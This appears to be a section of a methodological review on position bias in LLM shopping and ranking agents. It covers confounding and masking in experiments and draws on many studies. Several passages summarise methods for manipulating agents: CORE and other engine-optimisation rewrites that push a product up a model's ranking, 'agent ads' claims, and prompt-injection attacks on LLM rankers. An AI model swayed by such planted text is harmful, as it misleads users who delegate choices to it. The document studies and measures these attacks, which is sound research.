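Suppose the agent opens a lamp's page in 90% of runs when the lamp is listed first and 60% when it is listed fifth, and buys the lamp in 20% of the runs in which it opens the page. The lamp's choice share is then 18% in first place and 12% in fifth. The whole difference comes from how often the agent opens the page, and the agent shows no position bias among the lamps it has read about. A better description on the lamp's page would have no effect in runs where the agent never opens that page.

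Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, studied the two stages separately in 7,000 shopping sessions. They used five language models at various levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller.

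Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the list. Wadi and Ma compare this to the U-shaped curve in *Lost in the Middle*. Inspection is a better measure of neglect of the middle than the final choice, because the agent can open any number of pages. A high inspection rate at the ends therefore does not force down the rate in the middle, whereas a high purchase rate at the ends would leave fewer purchases for the middle.

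Among purchases, position effects appeared mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one, and it also helped in *Tampered ML*. Wadi and Ma conclude that what a listing displays may matter more than its position once people delegate the search.

These results are more reassuring than those from ACES, and reasoning effort may explain some of the difference. Asking for reasons is apparently not enough to remove the position effect. The grid prompt in ACES required a written comparison of all the products before the choice, and Claude and GPT-4.1 still chose from the top row about three quarters of the time. The same model at two effort settings should therefore count as two models until someone has checked that their position effects match.

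### Which offer arrives first

When agents negotiate with sellers, offers also differ in when they arrive. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some AI agents represented customers and others represented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searched for suitable restaurants, messaged some of them, received proposals with items and prices, and paid for one. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

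Unlike a request for a good lamp, each task had a best answer. A customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, and a purchase that missed any of them was worth nothing. The customer's gain was

$$\text{utility} = \text{value} \times \text{fit} - \text{price}$$

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent should therefore have paid for the cheapest proposal that met all the requirements, whenever it arrived.

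Bansal and colleagues report a severe first-proposal bias in every model they tested. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as quality did. For comparison, in the ACES text list, Claude's odds of choosing the first item were 7.5 times its odds of choosing the last, the steepest decline of any model.

The comparison is loose because arriving early and ranking high in a list may work differently. A model that reads eight listings sees them all before choosing, whereas an agent in the marketplace can accept a proposal before a second one arrives. The agent may be taking the first acceptable offer, and might choose well if it waited. Shuffling the proposals after they have all arrived would remove a preference for the first one, but would not show whether an agent is willing to wait.

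Early acceptance may also explain why customers in the study did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3. Their total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent with more results contacts more businesses that don't suit the customer, so the first proposals to arrive are worse, and the agent accepts one of them anyway. That cannot be the full explanation, because most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, messaged every business on its list and did no better as a result. The researchers also suspect that the longer lists confused some models, which then contacted the wrong businesses.

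*A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, which profiles 29 models, first examines whether a model engages with the content of the offers at all. It equates "position-locked" behaviour with first-proposal bias. The label fits a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which chose almost entirely by position in the audit by Buecheler and colleagues. It less clearly fits an agent that pays early, which may have read the first offer carefully and never seen another.

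### Studies in which position matters little

Position appears to have a minor influence in other experiments. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend skincare products from sets of ten. Each set had one product with a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine with invented names. Across 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and review counts accounted for 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, position for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. The remaining 9.9% was a mixture of interactions and unexplained variation.

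An influence's share of the variation depends on how much the products differ in other ways, so the figures for brand and position may not hold in other experiments. Brand accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in the larger experiment, but when Chu and Hou made all ten products identical except for their names, the real brand won all 670 trials. An invented brand needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to beat the real one half the time. In the larger experiment, the products differed in rating, price and reviews, so the name rarely decided the choice.

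A factor's contribution to variance grows with the square of the range over which researchers vary it, so its share depends on the set of products they test. Suppose Chu and Hou's products had differed a quarter as much in rating, price and reviews. If the influences simply add up, the contribution of those attributes would shrink by a factor of 16, from 82.4 to about 5.2 on the same scale, which is less than the 6.5 that position would still contribute. This estimate is rough because rankings don't behave exactly like sums. Pooling several models could also shrink the figure for position, since one model's bias towards the top would partly cancel another's bias towards the bottom.

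The ACES estimates fit this account. Being in the top row had the same effect on choice as an extra 0.25 stars with Claude, 0.13 with GPT-4.1 and 0.06 with Gemini. Position could multiply a product's choice share several times when the products were alike, but a modest difference in ratings could still outweigh it. The two studies therefore conflict less than "roughly a doubling of price" and "6.5% of variance" suggest.

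Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, argue that a large gap in quality hides a model's biases because the best option is easy to identify. So in their shopping tasks, the best product meets all of a customer's requirements and each of the others misses exactly one. To test for position bias, they move one of the weaker products to the first or last place and check whether the model switches to it.

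They also argue that the gap should not be too small, because choices between equal options are so random that the noise hides any bias. That seems too pessimistic for position bias. If the order changes from run to run, random choices spread evenly across the places in a list, so a position effect would still show up as an uneven spread. Model judges also showed the most position bias when the answers were close in quality. A request for a good lamp has no best option from which to measure a gap, so near-equal products are often all a researcher can arrange. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) takes a similar approach to consumer choices, varying the products and how they appear, and reports strong, systematic effects of order, ratings, prices and nudges.

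### Borrowed estimates

Researchers sometimes need a figure for position bias without running an experiment to measure it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents do the buying. Each product's score is

$$U_i = 0.15\,q_i - 0.30\,p_i + B_i$$

where *q* is quality, *p* is price and *B* is the sum of the agent's biases. The position bonuses in *B* come to 1.30, while quality and price together move the score over a range of only about 0.15. Position therefore dominates the simulated choices by assumption, as the paper acknowledges.

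The paper bases these values partly on the difference in accuracy between first and middle positions in *Lost in the Middle*, but finding an answer in a long input is a different task from choosing among products. The paper also infers from a 77:23 ratio that position effects are 8 to 10 times larger than the variation due to quality and price. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 would split its purchases between the top and bottom rows in that ratio if all the products were identical. That split cannot show how position compares with quality or price, because neither varies among identical products.

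When prices did vary in ACES, they affected choices much more than the simulation allows. A typical random price change was about 30%, which moved a product's score by 0.5 to 0.7 depending on the model. Position effects also varied too much to summarize with one number. The split between the rows was 74:26 with GPT-4.1, 58:42 with Gemini 2.5 Flash in August and 48:52 with its preview version. Anyone testing a new model, or an old one in a new interface, needs to measure the size and direction of its position effect before interpreting a change in choice share.

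## How position creates false effects and hides real ones

A position effect distorts a susceptibility measurement when the treated item and its control version appear in different positions. Statisticians call this distortion confounding. Its exact size can be calculated by splitting the measured gain into two parts.

Suppose a researcher tests a lamp's new description in some runs and its old description in others. Let *T*(*k*) and *C*(*k*) be the lamp's choice shares at position *k* with the new and the old text. Let *a*(*k*) be the fraction of new-text runs in which the lamp is at position *k*, and *b*(*k*) the same fraction for old-text runs. The measured gain is

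$$\sum_k a(k)\,T(k)-\sum_k b(k)\,C(k)=\sum_k a(k)\,[T(k)-C(k)]+\sum_k [a(k)-b(k)]\,C(k)$$

The first sum on the right is the effect of the text, averaged over the positions in which the new version appeared. The second sum is the confounding, which is zero if both versions appear in each position equally often or if the old version would win equally often in every position. Confounding therefore requires both a position effect and uneven placement.

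### Confounding with two lamps

In the two-item model with *d* = 1, moving one of two equally attractive lamps from second place to first adds 2*d* = 2 to its log-odds. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the first listing over the eighth in the ACES text list is about as large, so the example is strong but realistic. We assume the new description has a real pull of *t* = 0.5.

| Position of the lamp | Old text (*t* = 0) | New text (*t* = 0.5) | Gain from the text |
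|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.1% | 81.8% | 8.7 points |
| Second | 26.9% | 37.8% | 10.9 points |

Without a control version, a researcher who compares the lamp's share with the 50% expected of two equal lamps can get the sign of the text's effect wrong. Useless text that always comes first looks persuasive because its lamp wins 73% of runs, while useful text that always comes second looks harmful because its lamp wins 38%.

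A control version doesn't help if it appears in a different position from the new text. With the old text second and the new text first, the lamp's share rises from 27% to 82%. The apparent gain is 55 points, but the new text adds only 9 to 11 points when the position is fixed. By the formula above, 8.7 of the 55 points come from the text and 46.2 from the change in position. With the old text first and the new text second, the share drops from 73% to 38%, so a helpful description appears to lower it by 35 points.

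In log-odds, the error is the same size in both directions. If the new text's pull is *t*, the researcher measures *t* + 2*d* when the placement favours the new text and *t* − 2*d* when it favours the old. With *d* = 1, any new text with a pull below 2 looks harmful when the placement favours the old text.

The ACES estimates for GPT-4.1 are a less artificial example. An "Overall Pick" badge added 0.802 to a product's score, and the top row added 1.045. If a test compared a product with the badge in the bottom row to the same product without the badge in the top row, the measured effect would be about −0.24, and the badge would wrongly appear to make the model less likely to choose the product.

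Even a partial imbalance distorts the result. If the new text comes first in 60% of its runs and the old text in 40% of its runs, position adds a fifth of 46.2 points, or about 9 points, to the measured effect. That is roughly as large as the real effect, so the description would look about twice as persuasive as it is.

An item can rise in a model's ranking without any change to its text. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved one film through every place in a list, keeping its content and the other films the same, and recorded where a model ranked it. For films that the dataset marked as irrelevant to the user, the average rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions. In a ranker designed to be unaffected by position, the difference was 0.06. The chatbot rewrites in *E-GEO* raised products by a little over half a place. The tasks differ, so the ratio between the two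 effects means little, but a position effect of three places could easily hide a rewrite effect of that size.

The best positions in that test were early in the list, but the first was one of the worse ones. A researcher who assumed that the first position always helps, and put the control version there to avoid exaggerating the text's effect, would have exaggerated it.

### How position hides an effect

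Masking is the opposite error, in which the researcher misses a real effect of the text. Unfavourable placement is one cause, as in the comparison that made a useful description appear to cause a 35-point loss. Masking can also happen when both versions appear in every position equally often, because position determines nearly every choice and the text can change only a few.

Suppose *d* = 3.5, so the model picks the first of two equal lamps 97% of the time, as Llama-3.1-8B did in the audit of sales phrases. A description with *t* = 0.5 then raises the lamp's share from 97.1% to 98.2% when it is listed first and from 2.9% to 4.7% when it is listed second, an average gain of 1.5 points. With 200 runs for each version, split evenly between the orders, the standard error of that gain is about 1.7 points, so the researcher would probably report no effect. Without position bias, the same description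 would raise the lamp's share by 12 points, with a standard error of about 5.

The text has the same effect on the log-odds in both cases. Whether to use that effect or the small gain in share depends on the purpose. A seller who wants more sales from this model has little to gain from the rewrite. But a developer who fixes the position bias and keeps the low susceptibility figure may underestimate the text's influence, because the text will affect choices more once position affects them less.

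A fixed bad position can also exaggerate how far a successful text moves the model. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, which adds text to a product's listing and refines it until a language model ranks the product higher. Jin and colleagues gave the model ten products from an Amazon search and always tried to promote the last one. With its original text, that product never reached the top five, which they attribute to the models largely following the order of the list. With the best version of CORE, it came first in 80.3% of trials on average.

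The old and new texts were in the same position, so a change in position doesn't explain the gain. But the baseline was 0% partly because the product was listed last, and perhaps partly because of the product itself, since Amazon's tenth result may suit the search less well than its first. A product in the middle of the list would probably have started above 0%, leaving fewer points to gain. Converting shares to log-odds is the usual way to allow for a low starting point, but it doesn't work here because 0% has no finite log-odds.

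The same set-up understates the effect of weaker texts. A mild rewrite might lift a product from third place to first but still leave the tenth product outside the top five. If it were tested only on the tenth product, it would look useless.

### Choosing a target because it lost

A subtler error comes from how researchers choose which item to treat. Suppose they show the model two lamps, rewrite the description of the one that loses, and run the choice again. If that lamp now wins, they count the manipulation as a success, but the lamp might have won the second run with its original description. Errors in the other direction can't offset this, because the lamp starts with a recorded share of 0% and any change counts in favour of the new text.

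Suppose two lamps are equal and their descriptions are untouched. If the researcher draws a fresh random order for the second run, its result is independent of the first, so the earlier loser wins 50% of the time, and each of those wins is a false success.

Now keep the order the same, with *d* = 1, and let the model sample its answer independently in each run. The loser of the first run is the lamp in second place with probability 0.73 and the lamp in first place with probability 0.27. Its chance of winning the second run is

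$$0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.27 \times 0.73 = 0.39$$

The untouched text therefore counts as a success 39% of the time. If the researcher reverses the order for the second run, perhaps to be fair, this rises to 61%, because the text that lost the first run usually moves from the worse position to the better one. The next table gives the false success rate for three strengths of position effect.

| Second run | *d* = 0 | *d* = 1 | *d* = 3.5 |
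|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 50% | 39% | 6% |
| Fresh random order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed order | 50% | 61% | 94% |

Adding options lowers the rate at which a given lamp that lost earlier wins by chance. With eight equal lamps in a fresh random order, that rate is 12.5%. If a model always answers the same prompt the same way, the rate would be 0% when the order is kept. If the model always picks the first lamp, the rate could reach 100% when the order is reversed.

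An untreated rerun reveals the error. The researcher selects the losing lamp as before, but runs the second stage with the new text and again with the old. With *d* = 1, the same order and a description whose real effect is *t* = 0.5, the lamp wins 50% of the second-stage runs with the new text and 39% with the old, so the new text adds about 10 points. Without the rerun, the researcher would report that the new text had reversed half of the model's decisions.

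Selecting losers as targets also undermines attempts to balance position. Even if the researcher shows every pair in both orders, so that each lamp appears equally often in each place, 73% of the targets will be in second place when *d* = 1, because most losers are there. If the second run keeps the same order, the treated text is tested mostly in the worse position, which can shrink the measured effect. The same procedure can also inflate the effect by counting chance wins.

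In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a design of this kind from earlier work by Qian and colleagues. They ask a model which of several documents best answers a search query. They then pick a target from the documents it did not choose, add text meant to make the model favour it, and ask again. They count a success whenever the model switches to the target. The two-document tests include both orders of each pair. The researchers calculate the success rate from the treated runs alone, with no switch rate from an untreated rerun to subtract.

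In their experiments, chance switches were probably rare. The model Qwen3-1.7B switched to the target in only 3.3% of 4,096 pairs with one of the two added texts, and in 99.6% with the other. Unless the first text made the target less attractive, chance can't have caused switches in much more than 3.3% of pairs for that model. The likely reason is that the documents in each pair differed in relevance, so most choices were not close. Results near 100% would stay high after any plausible correction. Chance switches are a greater danger when success rates are moderate and the options are nearly equal, as is usual when several sellers offer similar lamps.

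### Reruns on public search engines

Public AI search engines change their answers often enough for this to matter outside the laboratory. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from Germany and the United States. Pairs of answers to the same prompt, from the same engine and country, named different items first 32% of the time. A seller who edits a page between two such answers and sees the product move to the top therefore has very little evidence that the edit caused the move.

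A few repeats before and after the edit may not be enough either. When the two items that most often came first were within 10 percentage points of each other, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs did so about 60% of the time. A different item could easily lead in each of two batches of eight runs, even if no page changed. When one item led by at least 40 points, eight runs nearly always identified it.

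Busch-Geertsema and colleagues cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the search, the writing of the answer or other parts of the system. Position may cause some of it, since an engine that retrieves pages in a different order also shows them to the model in a different order. An outside researcher can't see that order or hold it fixed. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues warn that a change in one prompt's answers after an intervention can be ordinary variation, and recommend testing many prompts before and after.

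*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, makes the same objection to simple before-and-after comparisons. It defines the effect of a rewrite as the average difference in results between the new and original text, with the query, engine, competing documents, order and timing either controlled or randomized. It recommends an untreated baseline and, where possible, a placebo of similar length, which would show whether a model responds to any edit.

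An example in the survey shows how much an untreated group can change the conclusion. Watanabe and Nakayashiki measured visits from ChatGPT to a website on which some pages had been optimised for AI search. Total visits rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. An analysis that allowed for this growth estimated that the optimisation increased visits by a factor of 1.82, and Martinez considers even that figure only suggestive.

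### LIVE-GEO

The most direct evidence of how order affects a comparison of persuasive texts comes from LIVE-GEO, a test of generative engine optimization (rewriting web content so that AI search systems rank it higher). In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands in obscure categories and published six product pages for each. Each brand's six products had the same specifications. One page had the original text, and the other five had rewrites by different methods, including CORE and a method from *E-GEO*.

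They gave the addresses of the six pages to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked each to read all the pages and rank the products. In one set of runs, all six products had the same price and only the order of the addresses varied. The first fixed order ran from the original text to CORE, and the second was its exact reverse, so CORE was last in one and first in the other. A third arrangement was random. CORE took first place for the following shares of brands:

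| Engine | CORE listed last | CORE listed first | Random order | Average needed in the four middle places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.8% | 93.8% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Grok | 37.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 76% |
| Gemini | 23.8% | 28.8% | 82.5% | 111% |

The last column is a consistency check. If only CORE's position mattered, and the random order put it in each of the six positions equally often, the random-order result would be the average of its shares at those positions. Two of those shares are known, so the other four must account for the rest of the total.

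On ChatGPT the results fit a simple position effect. CORE did best in first place, worst in last, and won about 82% of the time in between. Moving the same text from last place to first raised its wins from 59 brands to 75. A researcher who tested an old version of the text in last place and a new one in first could have credited the new wording with those 16 extra wins. But position did not create CORE's lead on ChatGPT, since even in last place CORE won far more than the one brand in six expected by chance.

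Kong and colleagues also repeated the random-order test on ChatGPT with the same text in the same order. The winner stayed the same for only 80% of brands, compared with 75% between the two opposite orders. The effect of order is therefore much clearer from the direction of the changes than from their number. In the repeat, CORE's total rose by one brand. Between the opposite orders, the winner changed for 20 brands and CORE's total rose by 16, so at most two of those changes went against it.

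Order also affected the other methods in ways that their own positions don't explain. When the order was reversed, E-GEO moved up from fifth position to second, yet its share of first places on ChatGPT fell from 13.8% to 3.8%, probably because CORE, its strongest rival, had moved to the top. Someone studying E-GEO alone might have concluded that a higher position hurts. Both fixed orders make this mistake easy, because Kong and colleagues sorted the methods by their average ranks in an earlier ChatGPT run, so each method's position was related to its own strength and its neighbours' strength.

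On Gemini, the leading method changed with the order. E-GEO led CORE 30.0% to 23.8% in the first fixed order, and CORE led E-GEO 28.8% to 27.5% in the reverse order. With 80 brands, those leads are five brands and one brand, so neither method had a clear lead in either order, and chance could account for the switch.

The gap between Gemini's fixed and random orders is much harder to explain. Both fixed-order results are more than 50 points below the random-order result of 82.5%. Even if CORE had won every brand when it was in one of the four middle places, its average over all six places would be only 75%. The random order was one shuffle per brand, so CORE may have landed in the middle somewhat more often than expected. That could explain the gap, but only if CORE also won nearly every time in the middle and did poorly at both ends.

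The arrangement of the other five pages may have mattered, since both fixed orders sort the pages by strength and a random order rarely does. Gemini's behaviour may also have changed between the runs. When the prices varied by up to 0.2% instead of being equal, CORE's share in the same random order was 66.3%, which is 16 points lower despite the nearly meaningless price change. The only run repeated without changes was on ChatGPT, so it is unknown how much Gemini's results vary between identical runs. The 50-point gap is not an estimate of a position effect until someone alternates the fixed and random orders on Gemini in the same period.

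Kong and colleagues randomise the order because ChatGPT's random-order result fell between its two fixed-order results. On Grok and Gemini it did not, so averaging the two extreme orders would have been a poor substitute for randomising. They also reuse the same shuffled order when they repeat a measurement. Shuffling roughly balances positions across 80 brands, but each brand keeps the advantage or handicap of its one order. The winner for a single brand may therefore be stable partly because its position never changes.

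The product names may also have confounded the results. Each included its method's label, such as "CORE", so a model could respond to the label as well as the text. When neutral names were assigned at random, CORE's share on ChatGPT was 76.3%, compared with 83.8% in a repeat with the labels visible. The share of Statistics Addition, a method that inserts figures, was 21.3% with neutral names and 12.5% with labels. CORE also had an advantage over the other methods because its final rounds of optimisation used rankings from ChatGPT itself.

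When a model favors two texts almost equally, order can decide which comes first while barely changing the rest of the ranking. Kong and colleagues gave the same descriptions and reviews directly to Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reversed their order. The two rankings of each brand's products had an average correlation of 0.85, but the top product was the same for only 43.6% of brands. Claude split nearly all its first places between the original text and E-GEO's rewrite, so a small order effect was enough to swap them. These results would look stable if measured by average rank but not if measured by choice share.

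### Popularity and position in a sorted list

Many real lists, such as bestseller lists and search results ranked by popularity, put the most frequently chosen items first. A model's preference for the top of such a list can therefore be mistaken for a tendency to follow the crowd.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied this with 48 newly generated songs, which the models knew only by title and lyrics. Agents took turns. Each saw all the titles, picked four songs to read, and then decided which of the four to recommend. The researchers compared three conditions in 13 models:

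| Condition | Recommendation counts | Order of the titles |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Hidden | Random for each agent |
| Weak influence | Visible | Random for each agent |
| Strong influence | Visible | Most recommended first |

If strong-influence agents ignored the counts and preferred titles near the top, the first song to receive a recommendation would move to the top. Later agents would pick it more often because of its position, and their recommendations would keep it there. The final counts would show one song far ahead of the others, just as they would if every agent had chosen songs for their popularity. Each agent's bias could be small, because the song's advantage would build with each recommendation.

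The weak-influence condition separates position from popularity by showing each agent the titles in a new random order. A preference for the top title therefore favours different songs for different agents, not consistently the most popular one. Any difference between the weak-influence and independent conditions is therefore an effect of the counts. For all 13 models, the distribution of recommendations differed significantly from the same model's distribution without counts.

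Hashemi and colleagues also measured inequality on a scale from 0, where all songs get equal shares of the recommendations, to nearly 1, where one song gets them all. The average was 0.446 in the independent condition, 0.706 with counts in random order and 0.794 with counts in sorted order. Three quarters of the increase therefore appeared with random order, where position could not favour any particular song. The further increase from sorting was not statistically significant, although sorting moved recommendations further from the independent ones in 12 of the 13 models.

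That further movement may reflect more than position bias. The sorted list came with a sentence telling the agents that the titles were in order of recommendations, which may have drawn their attention to popularity. Sorting also makes the popular songs easy to find among 48 titles, so an agent choosing by popularity can pick them without comparing all the counts.

Hashemi and colleagues checked for position bias separately by counting how often agents in the independent condition picked the title at each of the 48 positions. Most models picked about equally from the whole list, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early titles. People showed a much stronger preference for early titles in the Music Lab, the 2006 human experiment on which the study is based. If these preferences carry over to sorted lists, position inflates measured herding more for people than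 for models, and the study understates how much more models herd than people do.

An agent's position preferences may change once counts appear beside the titles. If it reads evenly through a list without numbers, it may start to concentrate on the top when counts are added. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge this and propose listing the songs in increasing order of popularity, a test they have not yet run. A general preference for early positions would then favour the least popular songs, while a response to popularity would favour the most popular ones at the bottom.

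The two explanations make opposite predictions in that test, but the same prediction in the usual sorted list. However, a model that favours the end of a list would also pick the popular songs at the bottom, and would appear to follow the crowd. The even pattern in the independent condition makes this unlikely for most of the 13 models, but recency effects are common enough elsewhere that anyone using the test on a new model would first need to check for them with the counts visible and the order random.

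## When the effect of the text depends on its position

If a researcher puts the old and new versions of a text in every position equally often, position no longer confounds the comparison. But the result is an average of the text's effects at each position, and it can mislead when those effects differ widely. An effect that changes with position is called an interaction.

Suppose that in a balanced test with two lamps, a new description adds an average of 10 points to a lamp's choice share. The description might add 10 points in each position, add 20 in first place and nothing in second, or add 30 in first place and subtract 10 in second. The test gives the same figure in all three cases, but a seller whose lamp is always listed second would gain 10 points in the first case, gain nothing in the second and lose 10 in the third.

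With two positions, detecting an interaction requires measuring four shares, one for each version of the text in each position. CORE's share rose from 73.8% to 93.8% when Kong and colleagues reversed the order of the pages, but that position effect doesn't show whether the rewriting had a larger effect in the first position.

### How averaging dilutes an effect

In the two-item model, suppose the new description has a pull of *t* = 0.5 in both positions and the old one has none. The table compares a language model without a position effect to one with a strong preference for the first position.

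| Position effect | Place | Old text | New text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | Either | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| *d* = 3 | First | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 points |
| *d* = 3 | Second | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 points |

With *d* = 3, the new text averages a 52.3% share in a balanced test, and the old text averages 50%. About four fifths of the visible effect has disappeared. Detecting the remaining 2.3 points with the same confidence takes about five times as many runs if the researcher compares the two versions separately in each position, and about 28 times as many if the researcher pools the positions first.

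Pooling also distorts the log-odds. Converting the share in each position to log-odds and then averaging gives the correct pull of 0.5, but converting the pooled share of 52.3% gives only 0.09.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of scale

The gains are small because the old text's share is already close to 100% in first place (a ceiling) and close to 0% in second (a floor). The description adds exactly 0.5 to the log-odds in both positions, so it doesn't interact with position on that scale. It does interact with position in percentage points, because the gain in second place is more than 1.5 times the gain in first.

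Effects can also be equal in percentage points but different in log-odds. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both 5 points, but the first adds 0.20 to the log-odds and the second adds 0.75.

The length of the list affects which position shows the larger gain in percentage points. In the ACES text list, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time and the eighth 4%. A description with a pull of 0.5 would raise those shares to about 41% and 6%, a gain of 11 points at the top and 2 at the bottom. With two lamps, the larger gain was in the worse position. The same pull changes a share most when the share is near 50%, and in a long list only the best positions have shares close to that.

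A finding that "the text works better at the bottom" is therefore incomplete without the scale used to measure the effect. Reversals are the exception, because a text that helps in one position and hurts in another does so on both scales.

### When the preferred position changes with the options

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that *d* depends on how good the options are, whereas the two-item model treats it as a fixed property of the language model. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two wall colours was better for a child's room, and which of two job applicants was stronger. The options in each pair came from the same quality level, out of four, and the models saw each pair in both orders. The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor.

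The models switched at different quality levels. For colours, Claude favoured the first option only at the top level, GPT-4o-mini at the top two and Llama at the top three. For applicants, GPT-4o-mini and Claude favoured the first only at the top level and Llama at the top two. These models are old. The researchers also chose colour pairs in which neither colour consistently won, which exaggerates how often order decides the choice, but that selection doesn't obviously explain why the preferred position changed with quality.

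With three options, being in the middle also affected whether a colour was chosen. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour at the second-lowest quality level. At the second-highest level, Llama chose the first and last colours equally often and never the middle one.

A balanced test can completely miss a large effect if the text of a listing can change which position the model prefers. Suppose a rewrite doesn't make the model favor the rewritten lamp over the other, but makes both lamps look better, and this changes the model's lean toward first place from *d* = −0.5 to *d* = 0.5. The rewritten lamp's share then rises from 38% to 62% in first place and falls from 62% to 38% in second, so the average change is zero. Yin and colleagues varied the quality of both options together, so nobody yet knows whether one seller's rewrite can change the preferred position.

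### Preferences hidden at low temperature

At temperature 0, each of the three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time at every level of colour quality, so each colour got about half the choices across the two orders. When Yin and colleagues repeated the comparisons at temperature 1, they found a significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level. They call these preferences fragile because order can override them, even though they are real.

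The two-item model explains why they disappear. When the choice is a single word, the temperature divides the log-odds, so halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles both *t* and *d*. In the example with *t* = 0.5 and *d* = 3, this reduces the average gain from 2.3 points to 0.3. At temperature 0, the text has no effect unless its pull is greater than 3, in which case the model always chooses the treated lamp.

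Yin and colleagues recommend querying a model repeatedly at a higher temperature to recover its hidden preference, which is good advice for that purpose. But if a shopping assistant runs at temperature 0, a rewrite with a pull of 0.5 gains no sales, so a test at temperature 1 would overstate its effect.

The job applications contain a real example of dilution. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose whoever was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time and chose the woman 54.8% of the time. These figures imply that a woman in the worse position won about 12% of the time, and a man in the worse position about 2%. In the two-item model, this means a pull of about 0.86 in favour of women and a position effect of about 2.85. Without the position effect, women would win about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough because it pools four professions and four quality levels, but it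 suggests that a nearly balanced share can hide a substantial preference.

### Top, middle and bottom of a list

A strong manipulation can look as if it makes position irrelevant. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, added a short claim to one of seven listings and, in some conditions, also supplied outside material that made the claim seem important. They placed the treated item at the top, middle or bottom of the list and recorded how often it ranked in the top two, which would happen 29% of the time by chance. These are the results for food supplements, pooled over eight models:

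| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| Weaker manipulation | 53% | 35% | 32% |
| Stronger manipulation | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Gain from the weaker one over the claim alone | 14 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Gain from the stronger one over the claim alone | 59 points | 76 points | 84 points |

Measured by gain over the claim alone, the stronger manipulation depends more on position than the weaker one, while the reverse is true of the raw rates. The weaker manipulation adds about the same amount at every position, and its raw rate falls sharply down the list mainly because the rate for the claim alone falls too. The stronger manipulation raises the rate to the ceiling at every position, so it adds most where the rate for the claim alone was lowest.

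The claim alone is an imperfect control because it also changes the listing, but Davidson and colleagues found that it usually had little effect. With the weaker manipulation, the gains at the top and bottom were also similar for job adverts (14 and 12 points) and holiday rentals (7 and 7). For beauty products they were 31 and 22 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

A ceiling doesn't explain every interaction in this experiment. For rentals, the stronger manipulation raised the item's chance of reaching the top two by 15 points when it was listed at the top (to 69%), 30 points in the middle (to 71%) and 30 points at the bottom (to 66%). These rates are all well short of 100%, and the effect in log-odds is about twice as large in the lower two positions as at the top. The manipulation may replace position as the basis for the choice instead of adding to it. Or the pattern may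 come from pooling models that the manipulation moved a lot with models that it hardly moved, so the same comparison would have to hold within individual models to count as good evidence.

### Gains by search rank

The paper that introduced generative engine optimization appeared to find an even larger interaction. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results for each query and measured how much of its answer drew on each page. They then compared several ways of rewriting the pages, broken down by Google rank:

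| Rewrite | Change for the first result | Change for the fifth result |
|---|---|---|
| Citing sources | −30.3% | +115.1% |
| Adding quotations | −22.9% | +99.7% |
| Adding statistics | −20.6% | +97.9% |
| More authoritative tone | −6.0% | +6.1% |
| More fluent writing | −2.0% | +2.2% |

Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once for this comparison, so the experiment can't show that citing sources helps a page at the bottom of the list and harms one at the top. The pages' shares of an answer add up to 100%, so if one page gains, another has to lose. The top page may have lost share because its competitors improved, and might have gained if it had been the only page rewritten. Martinez also attributes the pattern to this competition for shares.

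The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because each is relative to the page's own starting share. If all five pages had started with equal shares, the five percentage changes would add up to zero. For citing sources they add up to +123, so the fifth result probably started with a much smaller share than the first. A page that goes from 5% to 10% of an answer doubles its share but gains only 5 points, fewer than the 12 points a page loses by falling from 40% to 28%.

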